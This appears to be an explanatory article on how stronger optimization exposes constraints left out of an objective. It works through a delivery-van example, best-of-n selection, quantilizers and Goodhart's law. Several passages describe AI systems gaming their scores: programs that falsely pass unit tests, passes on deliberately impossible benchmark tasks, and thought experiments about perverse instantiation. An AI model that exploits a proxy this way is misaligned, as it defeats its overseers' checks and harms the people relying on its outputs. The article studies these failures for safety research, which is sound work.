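# How stronger optimization makes unstated constraints matter

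## The claim, and what it means for a constraint to be dormant or binding

Optimization is the search for the option that scores highest on some measure. A delivery firm optimizes when its software compares thousands of routes and keeps the cheapest. A developer optimizes a language model by adjusting it over many training steps so that its outputs earn more reward. In both cases someone has to say what counts as a good result, and they always leave some requirements out. For example, the firm's managers ask for cheap deliveries without adding that drivers should stay off the pavement.

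A recurring claim in AI safety is that such omissions do little harm while the search is weak but decide the outcome once it is strong. More surprisingly, the claim also applies to narrow goals. If this is right, confining a system to a small task (such as one van or one cauldron of water) does not by itself protect what people left unsaid, because small problems can have bad solutions and a strong enough search may find them.

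An *unstated constraint* is a limit that the person setting a goal wants respected but did not write into it. The *proxy* is the score the system optimizes, and the *true objective* is what its designer wants. The two differ wherever the designer cares about something the score omits. *Optimization strength*, or search power, is how far a process pushes its results towards high scores. Researchers measure it by the number of candidates tried, the number of training steps, the tokens (fragments of text) a language model spends on reasoning before it answers, or the distance from the system's default behaviour. *Goal breadth* is how much of the world a task covers, counted in variables, components, parties or steps. Strength and breadth can vary separately, and researchers disagree about which matters more.

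People mostly leave constraints unstated because they never think of breaking them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gave the standard illustration in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A stranger asks you to rescue their elderly mother from a burning house. Whether or not you agree to help, you wouldn't think of blowing up the house, although that would get her out. The request sounds safe because the listener discards terrible plans before considering them. Yudkowsky contrasts the listener with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever future scores highest on a function its user has defined. The device has no such filter, so any plan the user failed to rule out is still available to it.

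### Slack, binding and shadow price

Optimization theory has terms for constraints that make no difference. Suppose we choose x to make a score S(x) as high as possible, subject to a limit g(x) ≤ b. The *slack* is the unused room, b − g(x). If the slack is positive at the best solution, the limit is not restricting anything there. If it is zero, the solution is exactly on the limit. *Lecture 10-2*, from a Michigan State University course on optimization, follows the usual textbook wording in calling a constraint active, or binding, when it holds with equality at the optimum.

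The *shadow price* of a constraint is the rate at which the best attainable score would rise if the limit b increased slightly. In well-behaved problems, it equals the constraint's Lagrange multiplier λ. The multiplier is positive only if relaxing the constraint would raise the score. This leads to the rule of complementary slackness, λ(b − g(x)) = 0 at the optimum, which means that at least one of the slack and the shadow price is zero. *Shadow Values and Complementary Slackness*, a University of Vermont handout, illustrates the rule with a producer that has limited labour and limited capital. When only the labour limit binds, the shadow value of capital is zero because the producer already has unused capital and would gain nothing from more.

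All of this assumes that the constraint is in the problem. An omitted constraint cannot bind in the textbook sense, because the optimizer never has to meet it. If the chosen solution lies beyond the limit, the slack is negative and the constraint is, strictly speaking, *violated*. For an unstated constraint, "binding" therefore has to mean that the system would score lower if it had to respect the constraint. The constraint is *dormant* while the solutions the system actually finds happen to satisfy it, so that omitting it has made no difference so far.

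### A van with an unstated speed limit

Suppose a scheduler sets the cruising speed of one delivery van. Its score is the value of the time saved minus the cost of fuel. For simplicity, let S(v) = 100 − (90 − v)²/36, with v in km/h. The score is 0 at 30 km/h, rises to 100 at 90, and then falls because the extra fuel costs more than the extra time saved is worth. The scheduler starts at 30 and tries a speed 5 km/h higher at each step, stopping when the score no longer improves. Its optimization strength is the number of steps it is allowed to take.

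The depot manager has two speed limits in mind but has written down neither. The van should not exceed 50, because the route passes a school, and it should not exceed 120, because the tyres are not safe above that.

| Steps allowed | Speed chosen (km/h) | Score | Score lost if the limit of 50 applied | Score lost if the limit of 120 applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 55.6 | 0 | 0 |
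| 5 | 55 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 0 |
| 12 | 90 | 100 | 44.4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 100 | 44.4 | 0 |

The van keeps to the limit of 50 for four steps, then goes to 55 on the fifth. Nothing in the score refers to the limit, though a manager who read the logs of the first four steps could easily conclude that the scheduler respects it. The scoring rule and the size of the task, one van and one variable, are the same at the fifth step as at the fourth, and only the amount of search has increased.

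The slope of the score at 50 km/h is (90 − 50)/18, or about 2.2 points for each extra km/h. That would be the limit's shadow price if the manager wrote it in and the scheduler could search the whole range. Someone who knew the full curve could have calculated it before the van moved. The limit of 50 km/h is dormant for a four-step scheduler and binding for a twelve-step one. A limit of 120 km/h has a shadow price of zero, and more steps don't change that, because the score peaks at 90 km/h and a longer search still ends there.

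So some omitted constraints are harmless however strong the optimization is, while others are harmless only until a stronger search reaches them. The results of a weak search don't distinguish the two. The claim about strong optimization applies only to the second kind, since the tyre example shows that it isn't true of every omitted constraint.

Whether a constraint is dormant or binding depends on the rest of the score. If the firm stops paying for fuel and the manager deletes that term, the best speed becomes the van's top speed. If the van can reach 150, the tyre limit becomes binding, as the school limit already was. Omitting the tyre limit was harmless until the manager made this unrelated change.

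The shadow price is also a less reliable guide than the single-peaked curve suggests, because it measures the effect of relaxing a limit slightly, whereas an unstated limit is missing entirely. Imagine a score with a small peak at 45, a dip around 65 and a higher peak at 90, and an unstated limit of 60. The step-by-step scheduler stops at 45. Moving the limit from 60 to 61 would not improve the score, so the limit's price is zero. A scheduler that also samples distant speeds finds the peak at 90 and exceeds the limit. A zero price shows that a constraint is safe to omit only if the problem is convex, because then there can be no better peak further away.

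With a single van, the obvious remedy is to add "no more than 50" to the problem. It is harder to know which of the countless things nobody mentioned need writing down, and the researchers who developed the idea were mostly concerned with that question.

### Where the idea comes from

Stories about the gap between a wish and its wording are old. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, recalls Tithonus, who received immortality without youth and withered but could not die, and the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetched water until the house flooded. The genie in such stories is all-powerful from the start and its power never varies, so readers never see a weak genie grant the same wish harmlessly.

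The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the modern version of the claim in terms of variables. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), published on Edge.org in November 2014, had argued that the mythology around AI did more damage than the algorithms, and that fear of autonomous machines drew attention away from the physical devices that do the harm. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) responded that the concern was the quality of a machine's decisions, as measured by an objective that people had specified, not consciousness. When a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, Russell wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

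Russell's "often" is needed because an omitted variable moves only if moving it helps the score. Danger to schoolchildren is absent from the van's objective but rises with speed, so the scheduler allows any amount of it to save a minute. The scheduler does not maximize danger, though, and the danger stops growing at 90 because the fuel term limits the speed. A variable with no connection to the score, such as the colour of the van, is unaffected. Russell's remark adds a mechanism that the genie stories lacked. The score sets no rate of exchange between what it counts and what it leaves out, so the optimizer can give up a great deal of what is left out for a tiny gain in what is counted. Russell (2022) later argued more broadly, in *If We Succeed*, that designing machines to optimize a fixed, known objective will become untenable in real applications because people cannot specify objectives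 completely and correctly. He proposed machines that are uncertain about the objective instead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the general failure *perverse instantiation* earlier in 2014, in his book *Superintelligence*. It occurs when an AI satisfies its goal in a way its programmers did not intend. John Danaher sets out the main example in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile and imagine it telling jokes, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin would be easier. If the programmers forbid interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

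Bostrom answers the objection that such a clever machine would surely know what its programmers meant. He says it may well know, but its final goal does not mention their meaning, so "the AI will care about what we meant only instrumentally". Understanding a constraint does not by itself give the machine a reason to keep it. Danaher notes that critics, including Richard Loosemore, think this assumes a kind of AI that nobody has to build. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, asked why a machine that could not understand an instruction to avoid disturbing the world would understand the accompanying instruction to make ten paperclips. This question has more force for a language model, which takes its instructions in ordinary prose, than for a program with a hand-written score.

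Yudkowsky's term *unforeseen maximum* describes the mistake more exactly. Let U be the score and V the designer's own standard of goodness. The designer considers the options that come to mind, finds that x has the highest U among them, sees that x is also good by V, and concludes that maximizing U is a good idea. But the machine searches a larger set, which contains some x′ with U(x′) > U(x) and a far lower V. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber reasoned this way at the 2009 Singularity Summit, when he proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing its sensory data. He expected it to take up science and art, which both find patterns in experience. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, suggested that the AI could score higher by building a device that encrypts monotonous strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key, so that data that looked random suddenly compresses to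 almost nothing.

The definition requires a low V because an option that nobody foresaw may be excellent, and finding such options is much of the reason for using AI. The same inequality describes the van example if we replace the options that come to the designer's mind with the options that a weak system can reach. The four-step scheduler's best option is acceptable, but adding a fifth step makes more options available, including one that scores higher and is unacceptable.

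*Edge instantiation* is a stronger thesis about where the unforeseen maximum lies. Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article last edited in March 2016, proposes that for most goals people might write down, the maximum sits at a "weird extreme" of the possible solutions. Ambiguity alone would not produce this, since an ambiguous instruction might by luck receive its ordinary reading. Maximizing selects against the ordinary reading. A machine that makes as many smiling faces as it can must make each of them as small as possible, and ends up with molecular ones. (The statistical cousin of this thesis, extremal Goodhart, concerns proxies that track the true objective only over ordinary cases.)

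In the article's other example, an agent has the narrow task of filling a cauldron. If its score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workshop. Suppose the designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It builds helpers within that allowance, they build more helpers, and the workshop floods again. Suppose instead that the score is capped, with 1 for a cauldron holding four buckets and 0 otherwise. Refilling the cauldron over and over, in case something removes the water, might raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, so a maximizer of expected score would keep refilling it. Keeping the floor dry would lower the expected score by only 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, a loss that has little to do with how much damage the flooding does. A maximizer breaks an unstated limit for any gain above zero, and even with a capped goal it can still gain by making success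 more certain. *Superintelligence 12* reports the same argument from Bostrom about an AI whose goal is exactly ten paperclips and which can always do a little more to make sure that there are ten.

Edge instantiation is a hypothesis, as Yudkowsky says. It rests on thought experiments and on his stated premises that a maximizing process does not automatically pick out what people meant and that human values are too complicated to write down in full. It is also the version of the claim that depends most on search power. Yudkowsky considers the problem much less severe for agents that are not advanced, because an agent that searches only a small part of the solution space may find only normal-looking solutions. An agent that had learned to value human smiles could spend its early life making people happy. Its designers would see everything going well, or see small failures and patch them, and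 would have good evidence for believing they had dealt with the problem.

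## How stronger search finds rare solutions that break unstated rules

Suppose the delivery firm asks a language model to plan one van's morning round. The model writes a different plan each time it is asked, and one plan in 10,000 sends the van along the pavement to get past the traffic. The firm scores plans only by time and fuel use, and a pavement plan beats every plan that keeps to the road.

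A firm that asks for one plan will almost certainly get one that keeps to the road. But it can also ask for n plans and keep the one with the highest score, which researchers call *best-of-n*. It then chooses a pavement plan whenever the n plans include at least one. If a single draw produces such a plan with probability p, the chance that none of the n draws does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of choosing one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.0001 and the same van, model and score, that chance is about 0.1% for 10 plans, 9.5% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 100,000.

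Small searches give little warning of this. A manager who checked the winners of a hundred best-of-10 searches would have about a 90% chance of finding no plan that breaks the unwritten rule about pavements, but a single best-of-100,000 search would almost certainly pick one.

The same arithmetic makes repeated sampling useful. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a language model tried each maths problem in a set 10,000 times, and on many problems it rarely reached the correct answer. A larger search finds both good and bad rare solutions, and the score alone determines which one is selected.

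### Measuring the strength of a search

The number of candidates is the easiest measure of search strength to read, but it means little unless we also know how the system chooses among them. Majority voting, for example, returns the most common answer, so a plan that appears once in 10,000 draws almost never wins, and extra draws make it even less likely to win.

A second measure, the *KL divergence*, compares the model's ordinary distribution over outputs, π_ref, with the distribution π after selection or training for high scores. It is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero if the distribution hasn't changed, and it grows as outputs that used to be rare become more common. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

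For best-of-n, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that score below it. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed, so its density is 1. The rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), so the logarithm in the definition of KL is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n, which gives the formula.

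| Plans drawn, n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of choosing a pavement plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 99.995% |

Each hundredfold increase in n adds only about 4.6 nats of KL. While the risk is small, it is roughly n × p, so each extra nat multiplies it by about 2.7. Plotted against KL, the risk therefore looks flat and then rises steeply, although nothing special happens at any particular number of draws.

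Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n is, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws. If the pavement plan is one fixed text with probability 0.0001, the divergence can't exceed log 10,000, so 100,000 draws give about 9.2 nats rather than the formula's 10.5. If the model words the plan in countless ways, the figure in the table is nearly right.

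KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much optimization different methods have done. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized language models by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, in which each training step adjusts the model towards outputs that earned more reward. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same amount of optimization. The divergence also grew at different rates. With best-of-n, which always draws from the original model, it grew roughly with log n, reaching about 6 nats at 1,000 draws and 10 at 60,000. With reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

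Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare different methods, because some changes to a model add divergence without affecting its score, while others add very little divergence but change its behaviour a great deal. In the van example, training the planner to write in rhyme would add many nats and might leave the pavement plans as rare as before. A change that raised their frequency from 0.01% to 1% and altered nothing else would add only 0.036 nats. Best-of-10 adds 1.4 nats and raises their frequency to just 0.1%.

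Training steps are hard to compare, even between two runs of the same method, because step sizes vary. Training also changes p, which the best-of-n calculation assumes is fixed. After reinforcement learning rewards one pavement plan, the model becomes more likely to propose another, so the risk can grow faster than that calculation implies.

Reasoning effort, counted in tokens, measures the number of candidates even less directly. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish methods that generate many solutions and select one from methods, such as reasoning and critique, that refine a single solution, though they add that practical systems often combine the two. A model that uses 20,000 tokens before it answers might compare fifty routes or work out one in detail. It might also use some of them to notice that the van would be on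 the pavement, which blind drawing can't do. So tokens can't be converted into draws at any general rate, and a finding about one measure may not apply to another.

### What the calculation assumes

The 99.995% figure assumes that every draw is independent and has the same p. Suppose instead that only one round in ten passes a pavement wide enough for a van, and that on those rounds the model suggests using it in one plan out of 1,000. The average is still one in 10,000, but a search of 100,000 plans now produces a pavement plan on only about 10% of rounds, because the others have no pavement wide enough. The chance also falls when draws resemble each other. If the model keeps returning to its first idea, 1,000 draws give far fewer than 1,000 separate chances of something unusual.

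The assumption that the pavement plan has the highest score matters more. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular output y as F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y and G is the chance that it scores lower. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 takes a quiet back street, stays on the road and scores higher than the pavement plan. If we treat the pavement plans as a single output, F is 0.999 and G is 0.9989. The chance of choosing the pavement is 0.1% with 10 draws and peaks at 3.5% with about 1,000. With 100,000 draws it is practically zero, because the search has almost certainly found the back street.

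In this version, a moderately strong search is the most dangerous. If pavement plans instead scored no better or worse than the rest, best-of-n would choose them at their base rate of one in 10,000 for any n. So the claim that stronger search breaks more unstated rules holds only if rule-breaking plans have the very highest scores. Rarity alone doesn't give them those scores, but a positive shadow price is some reason to expect them.

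### When the search stops at the first success

Many searches stop at the first plan that passes a test, such as finishing the round by noon, instead of looking for the best plan. Stroebl and colleagues call this verification, as opposed to ranking, and the two require quite different calculations.

Let p be the probability that a single draw is a pavement plan that passes, and s the probability that it is an ordinary plan that passes. The search discards plans that fail and draws again, so any plan it accepts breaks the norm with probability p/(p + s), whatever the budget. The budget only affects whether the search finds a passing plan. Within n draws, the search returns a norm-breaking plan with probability p/(p + s) × [1 − (1 − p − s)^n]. The table again uses p = 0.0001.

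| Rate at which ordinary plans succeed, s | Share of accepted plans that break the norm | Chance of returning such a plan within 10 draws | Within 1,000 | Within 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |

On the easy round in the first row, the search usually stops after about ten draws, so a budget of 100,000 adds no danger because the search never uses it. Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling agent, by contrast, kept going after it had succeeded. In the last row, no ordinary plan can pass, so every success is a violation and the figures are the same as for best-of-n. The danger therefore depends on how hard the task is as well as how hard the system searches. A firm can move from the first row to the last without changing the system, by moving the deadline from noon to eleven and then to half past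 ten, until only a plan that puts a van on the pavement can meet it.

This makes the effect of a better model hard to predict. If the model improves at ordinary planning, so that s rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 while p stays the same, the share of accepted plans that break the norm falls from 50% to 1%. If p and s both rise tenfold, the share stays at 50%.

Stroebl and colleagues measured something close to this share in programming. They had language models write programs until one passed the unit tests (short automatic checks) of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then ran the passing programs against much larger hidden sets of tests. A program that passed the first set but failed the second was a false pass, because it broke a requirement that the unit tests didn't check. Weaker models produced false passes more often. This pattern held across several families of models, though a subset of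 tasks with poor tests accounted for much of it. More attempts can't lower the share of false passes for a given task, so some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with an unlimited budget. The false passes were also worse at following the prompt's naming and line-length rules, which no test checked.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) seems to contradict this by finding that stronger generators produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks more often, but both results can be true if they concern different fractions. Suppose a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and a strong one 20% of the time. All correct programs pass the tests, as do 5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 10% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs are twice as likely to pass, but they make up only 2.4% of its accepted programs, compared with about 31% for the weak model. The share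 of accepted programs that are wrong matters most to someone who relies on those programs, while the rate at which wrong programs pass matters to someone who wants to know whether the tests still catch mistakes.

A larger budget can raise the overall share of violations even when each search stops at the first pass. The share is constant for a single task, but firms usually run many. In an equal mix of rounds from the first two rows of the table, with 10 draws per round, nearly all the successes come from easy rounds, and about 0.25% of the accepted plans use the pavement. With 100,000 draws, the hard rounds succeed too, and 25% of the accepted plans use the pavement. The overall share rises because the extra draws add successes on the rounds where violations are common, even though no single round's share gets worse.

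Stroebl and colleagues also found that problems needing more attempts tended to be harder and more prone to false passes. They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty between 0 and 8. With a realistic penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models, even if computation was free.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) is a real set of tasks with s = 0, made by altering the tests in two existing coding benchmarks. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, a test might require f(2) to equal 5 instead of 4. In the other version, the tests contradict each other. A model can decline the task or fail it, but any program that passes must violate the specification, so the pass rate is a rate of violations.

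Impossible tasks also arise by accident. While preparing *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up coding benchmark, engineers found 15 tasks whose instructions and graded tests required different things. They repaired ten and discarded five. In another task, the testing environment lacked necessary software, so the system skipped the test and recorded a failure. A developer who doesn't know about such a defect will take a pass as a sign of skill.

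### Quantilizers

If the highest-scoring actions cause the trouble, one response is to avoid always picking the top one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea in a 2016 workshop paper on what she called *quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts from a distribution D over actions that people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and draws one at random, in proportion to D, from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that D includes.

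The limit on harm takes two steps to derive. Inside the top fraction, the quantilizer multiplies each action's probability by 1/q, and outside it the probability is zero. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) So if Q(a) is the probability of action a under the quantilizer, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every a. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that a does and the score omits. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

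E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q.

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under D. This bound holds even if nobody knows c, so it covers constraints the designer never thought of.

Suppose human dispatchers send a van along the pavement once in 10,000 rounds. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 1,000. The limit rises to 1 in 100 with q = 0.01, and to 100% with q = 0.0001, which is no protection. In this example the actual risk equals the limit, because pavement plans score highest, so they all fall inside the top fraction. A smaller q means a stronger search, and each halving of q doubles the risk.

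Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as before, because its density n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for the Rényi family of divergences under best-of-n. The divergence in this family that depends only on the largest ratio of new to old probability is log n. It is a better guide than KL to rare disasters, because KL averages over outputs and can stay small while one terrible output becomes a hundred times as likely.

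MIRI adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way, because if a strategy puts extra weight on some action, the hidden harm may lie in that action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this also rules out some natural compromises. When the possible actions form a continuum, a system that always takes the single action with the best weighted mix of score and resemblance to human behaviour has no limit on its losses.

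The case for quantilizing depends on the score omitting only harms, not benefits. A quantilizer discards low-scoring actions, and some of those may have benefits that the score omits. For example, a dispatcher who holds a van back to let an ambulance through loses points, so that action falls outside the top tenth from which the quantilizer chooses. Carey shows that if the unstated part of the objective can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good but only boundedly bad, either imitating or maximizing has a better guarantee than anything in between.

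The average harm under D must also be finite and, for practical purposes, small. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building such systems from language models, points out that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit. A catastrophe that almost never happens under D can still be bad enough to make the average harm too large for the guarantee to be useful.

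MIRI also concedes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The bound applies to each choice separately, so the factors multiply when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Ten successive choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under D.

Carey's experiments were less encouraging than the theory. He used three simulated environments with misleading scores, in which some agents pursued the score and others imitated or quantilized recorded human play. One environment rewarded a car between two hills for being far to the right, although the aim was to finish quickly. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to move. The third was a pinball game in which players can earn points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

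In all three, the maximizers exploited the score and did badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers beat them. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and the pinball game, although the theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. These quantilizers learned from a limited number of recordings (380 for pinball) and only approximated the behaviour that the theorems describe, so the results depend as much on the training as on the idea. One of the people behind a rival proposal for risk-averse AI wrote, in a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

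The easiest way to build a quantilizer is to draw about 1/q samples from a model of human behaviour and return the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this gains little. Choosing the best of a thousand samples gives about ten bits of selection, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000, and spending the same money on a larger or better-trained model might gain more. Also, nobody can write down a distribution of actions that is safe to sample from many times. A language model prompted to describe what a good and capable person would do may sometimes imitate a less scrupulous person. With enough samples, it may imitate a deceptive AI posing as a person.

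The post's main objection is that the bound is tightest on the tasks where people need it least. A random good person's plan is very unlikely to cause a disaster, but it is equally unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. If only one human plan in a million would solve the problem, q must be about one in a million to find that plan reliably, and the bound then allows a million times the base rate of harm. One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of optimizer on tasks where the starting distribution is already safe and success needs only light filtering, and were never meant to make such models safer.

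## Why a proxy that works for ordinary solutions fails for extreme ones

A quantilizer limits its search because the score may be a less reliable measure of the intended goal at the top of its range than in the middle. Researchers discuss this problem as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

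*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can follow from selection alone. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with different aims exploits the measure.

### Noise and changes of regime

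In *regressional Goodhart*, the proxy is the goal plus noise, M = G + noise. If the delivery firm times each plan on a single morning, the result depends on both the plan and the traffic, and the fastest plan probably got lucky with traffic. Suppose quality and luck are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Plans that score 4 points above average are then only 2 points better than the average plan, on average. Even so, the top-scoring plan is still the firm's best choice.

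*Extremal Goodhart* is more dangerous. The proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases, but extreme scores occur under conditions where that relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

One reason is *model insufficiency*, where the proxy is a simplification that fits only the observed range. Suppose the true goal is G = M − M³/300, where M is the proxy score, and the firm has only seen scores from 0 to 3. In that range G is within 3% of M, so treating the score as the goal is reasonable. But G peaks at 6.7 when M is 10 and falls to −6.7 when M is 20.

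The other reason is a *change in regime*. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the goal G equals M + x when the proxy score M is at most a, and M + y when it is higher. With x = 0, a = 10 and y = −50, a score of 10 is worth 10 and a score of 11 is worth −39. Careful analysis of enough data might reveal the missing cubic term, but data from scores below 10 contain no information about y.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency* that people may not be able to observe a proxy breaking down under weak optimization, and that once optimization is strong enough, the system can behave very differently with little or no warning. They expect four kinds of proxy failure to appear at roughly increasing levels of optimization power, with regressional failure first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A developer who has dealt with noise, which causes the regressional failure, therefore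 has no reason to think the other three are under control.

In principle, a designer could assign probabilities to everything that might go wrong at high scores and correct for it. With simple noise this can work very well. Suppose the score is the goal's value plus an error, the goal's value has a standard normal distribution, and the error is always +10 or −10. A score of 11.2 then almost certainly means a goal value of 1.2, because a value of 21.2 practically never occurs. But in the extremal case, a search selects proposals that look good according to the designer's probabilities, and those same probabilities must account for the proposals' flaws.

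For example, an AI might be given the narrow task of removing one tumour from one patient. It has learned from records of surgeons cutting out tumours, with each operation scored by how few cancer cells remained. In those records, high scores correlate with survival. The AI can now use a scalpel, use a laser or dissolve the patient in acid. The laser and the acid are both unlike anything in the records, and both remove more cancer than a scalpel. The patient's survival was an unstated constraint that made no difference as long as the AI copied surgeons.

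Forbidding everything unfamiliar would rule out the laser too. One proposed compromise is to have the AI also preserve the things that usually accompany a good score. Patients whose surgery succeeds live for years afterwards, thank the surgeon and pay more tax, so requiring these outcomes would rule out the acid. But these patients also develop dementia more often, because they live longer. An AI that preserved all these patterns would keep the dementia risk and might prompt patients to thank the surgeon.

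### When errors have heavier tails than the goal

These models show that a proxy can fail at the extremes, but not when to expect it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the simplest general case, M = G + ξ, where the discrepancy ξ is independent of the goal G. What happens to G among the options with the highest M depends on the *tails* of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

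Suppose half of all delivery plans are good, worth 1 point, and half are bad, worth 0. Each plan's score is its true value plus an error that doesn't depend on whether the plan is good or bad. The error is normally distributed in the light-tailed case and follows a power law in the heavy-tailed case, where it is never below 0.5 and exceeds any larger value x with probability (0.5/x)³. Both errors have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

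| Share of plans the firm keeps | Good plans among them, normal error | Good plans among them, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 52% | 86% | 96% |
| Top 7% | 99.8% | 89% |
| Top 1% | 99.97% | 77% |
| Top 0.08% | over 99.99% | 63% |
| Top one in a million | over 99.99% | 51% |

With heavy-tailed errors, the cut-off for the top 1% is a score of 3. A good plan needs an error of at least 2 to reach it, which has probability 1/64, while a bad plan needs an error of at least 3, which has probability 1/216. Good plans therefore make up 77% of those kept. At one in a million, the cut-off is 51. An error of at least 50 is hardly more likely than an error of at least 51, so being good is almost no advantage. With normal errors, each extra point of error is much rarer than the one before, so a good plan's one-point advantage matters more as the cut-off rises.

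A firm that tested both scores by keeping the top half of its plans would prefer the power-law score, since 96% is better than 86%. It would discover its mistake only if it kept a smaller fraction of the plans.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems follow the same pattern. When goal and error are both normal, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls to zero, but extremely slowly, and the average goal keeps rising. When the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, the average goal reaches a plateau. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimization is useless but harmless. In their strong version, the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, and the average goal rises, then falls back to its value without selection. If both follow power laws, the proxy is excellent at the extremes when the goal has the heavier tail, but negatively correlated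 with the goal there when the error does.

They also offer a rule of thumb for power-law errors: keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule's accuracy also depends on the goal's tail. In their example where goal and error both follow power laws, harm begins only when the share kept falls to about one candidate in four million, although the rule puts the limit near one in 256.

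Independence also limits how bad the result can be, because a good plan always needs less luck than a bad one to reach a given score. Selection can therefore never push the share of good plans below its starting value of 50%. The same argument works for any independent error. Strong selection can erase all the gains from moderate selection, but it cannot make the average value of the goal lower than it would be with no selection.

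The result can be worse only if the error depends on the goal. Suppose the bad plans get the power-law error and the good ones get the normal error, with the same average and spread in both groups. Good plans then make up 95% of the top 15%, 30% of the top 0.3% and practically none of the top 0.1%. This is closer to the pavement example, where breaking an unwritten rule makes the extraordinary score possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit even though the error has zero average and the same variance at every level of the goal, so a designer who checked only those two figures would miss the problem.

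*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption throughout. It calls the effect *benign* if the correlation disappears but the goal still rises to its maximum, *weak* if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum. This definition of "strong" is stricter than the earlier paper's, which required only a return to the unselected average.

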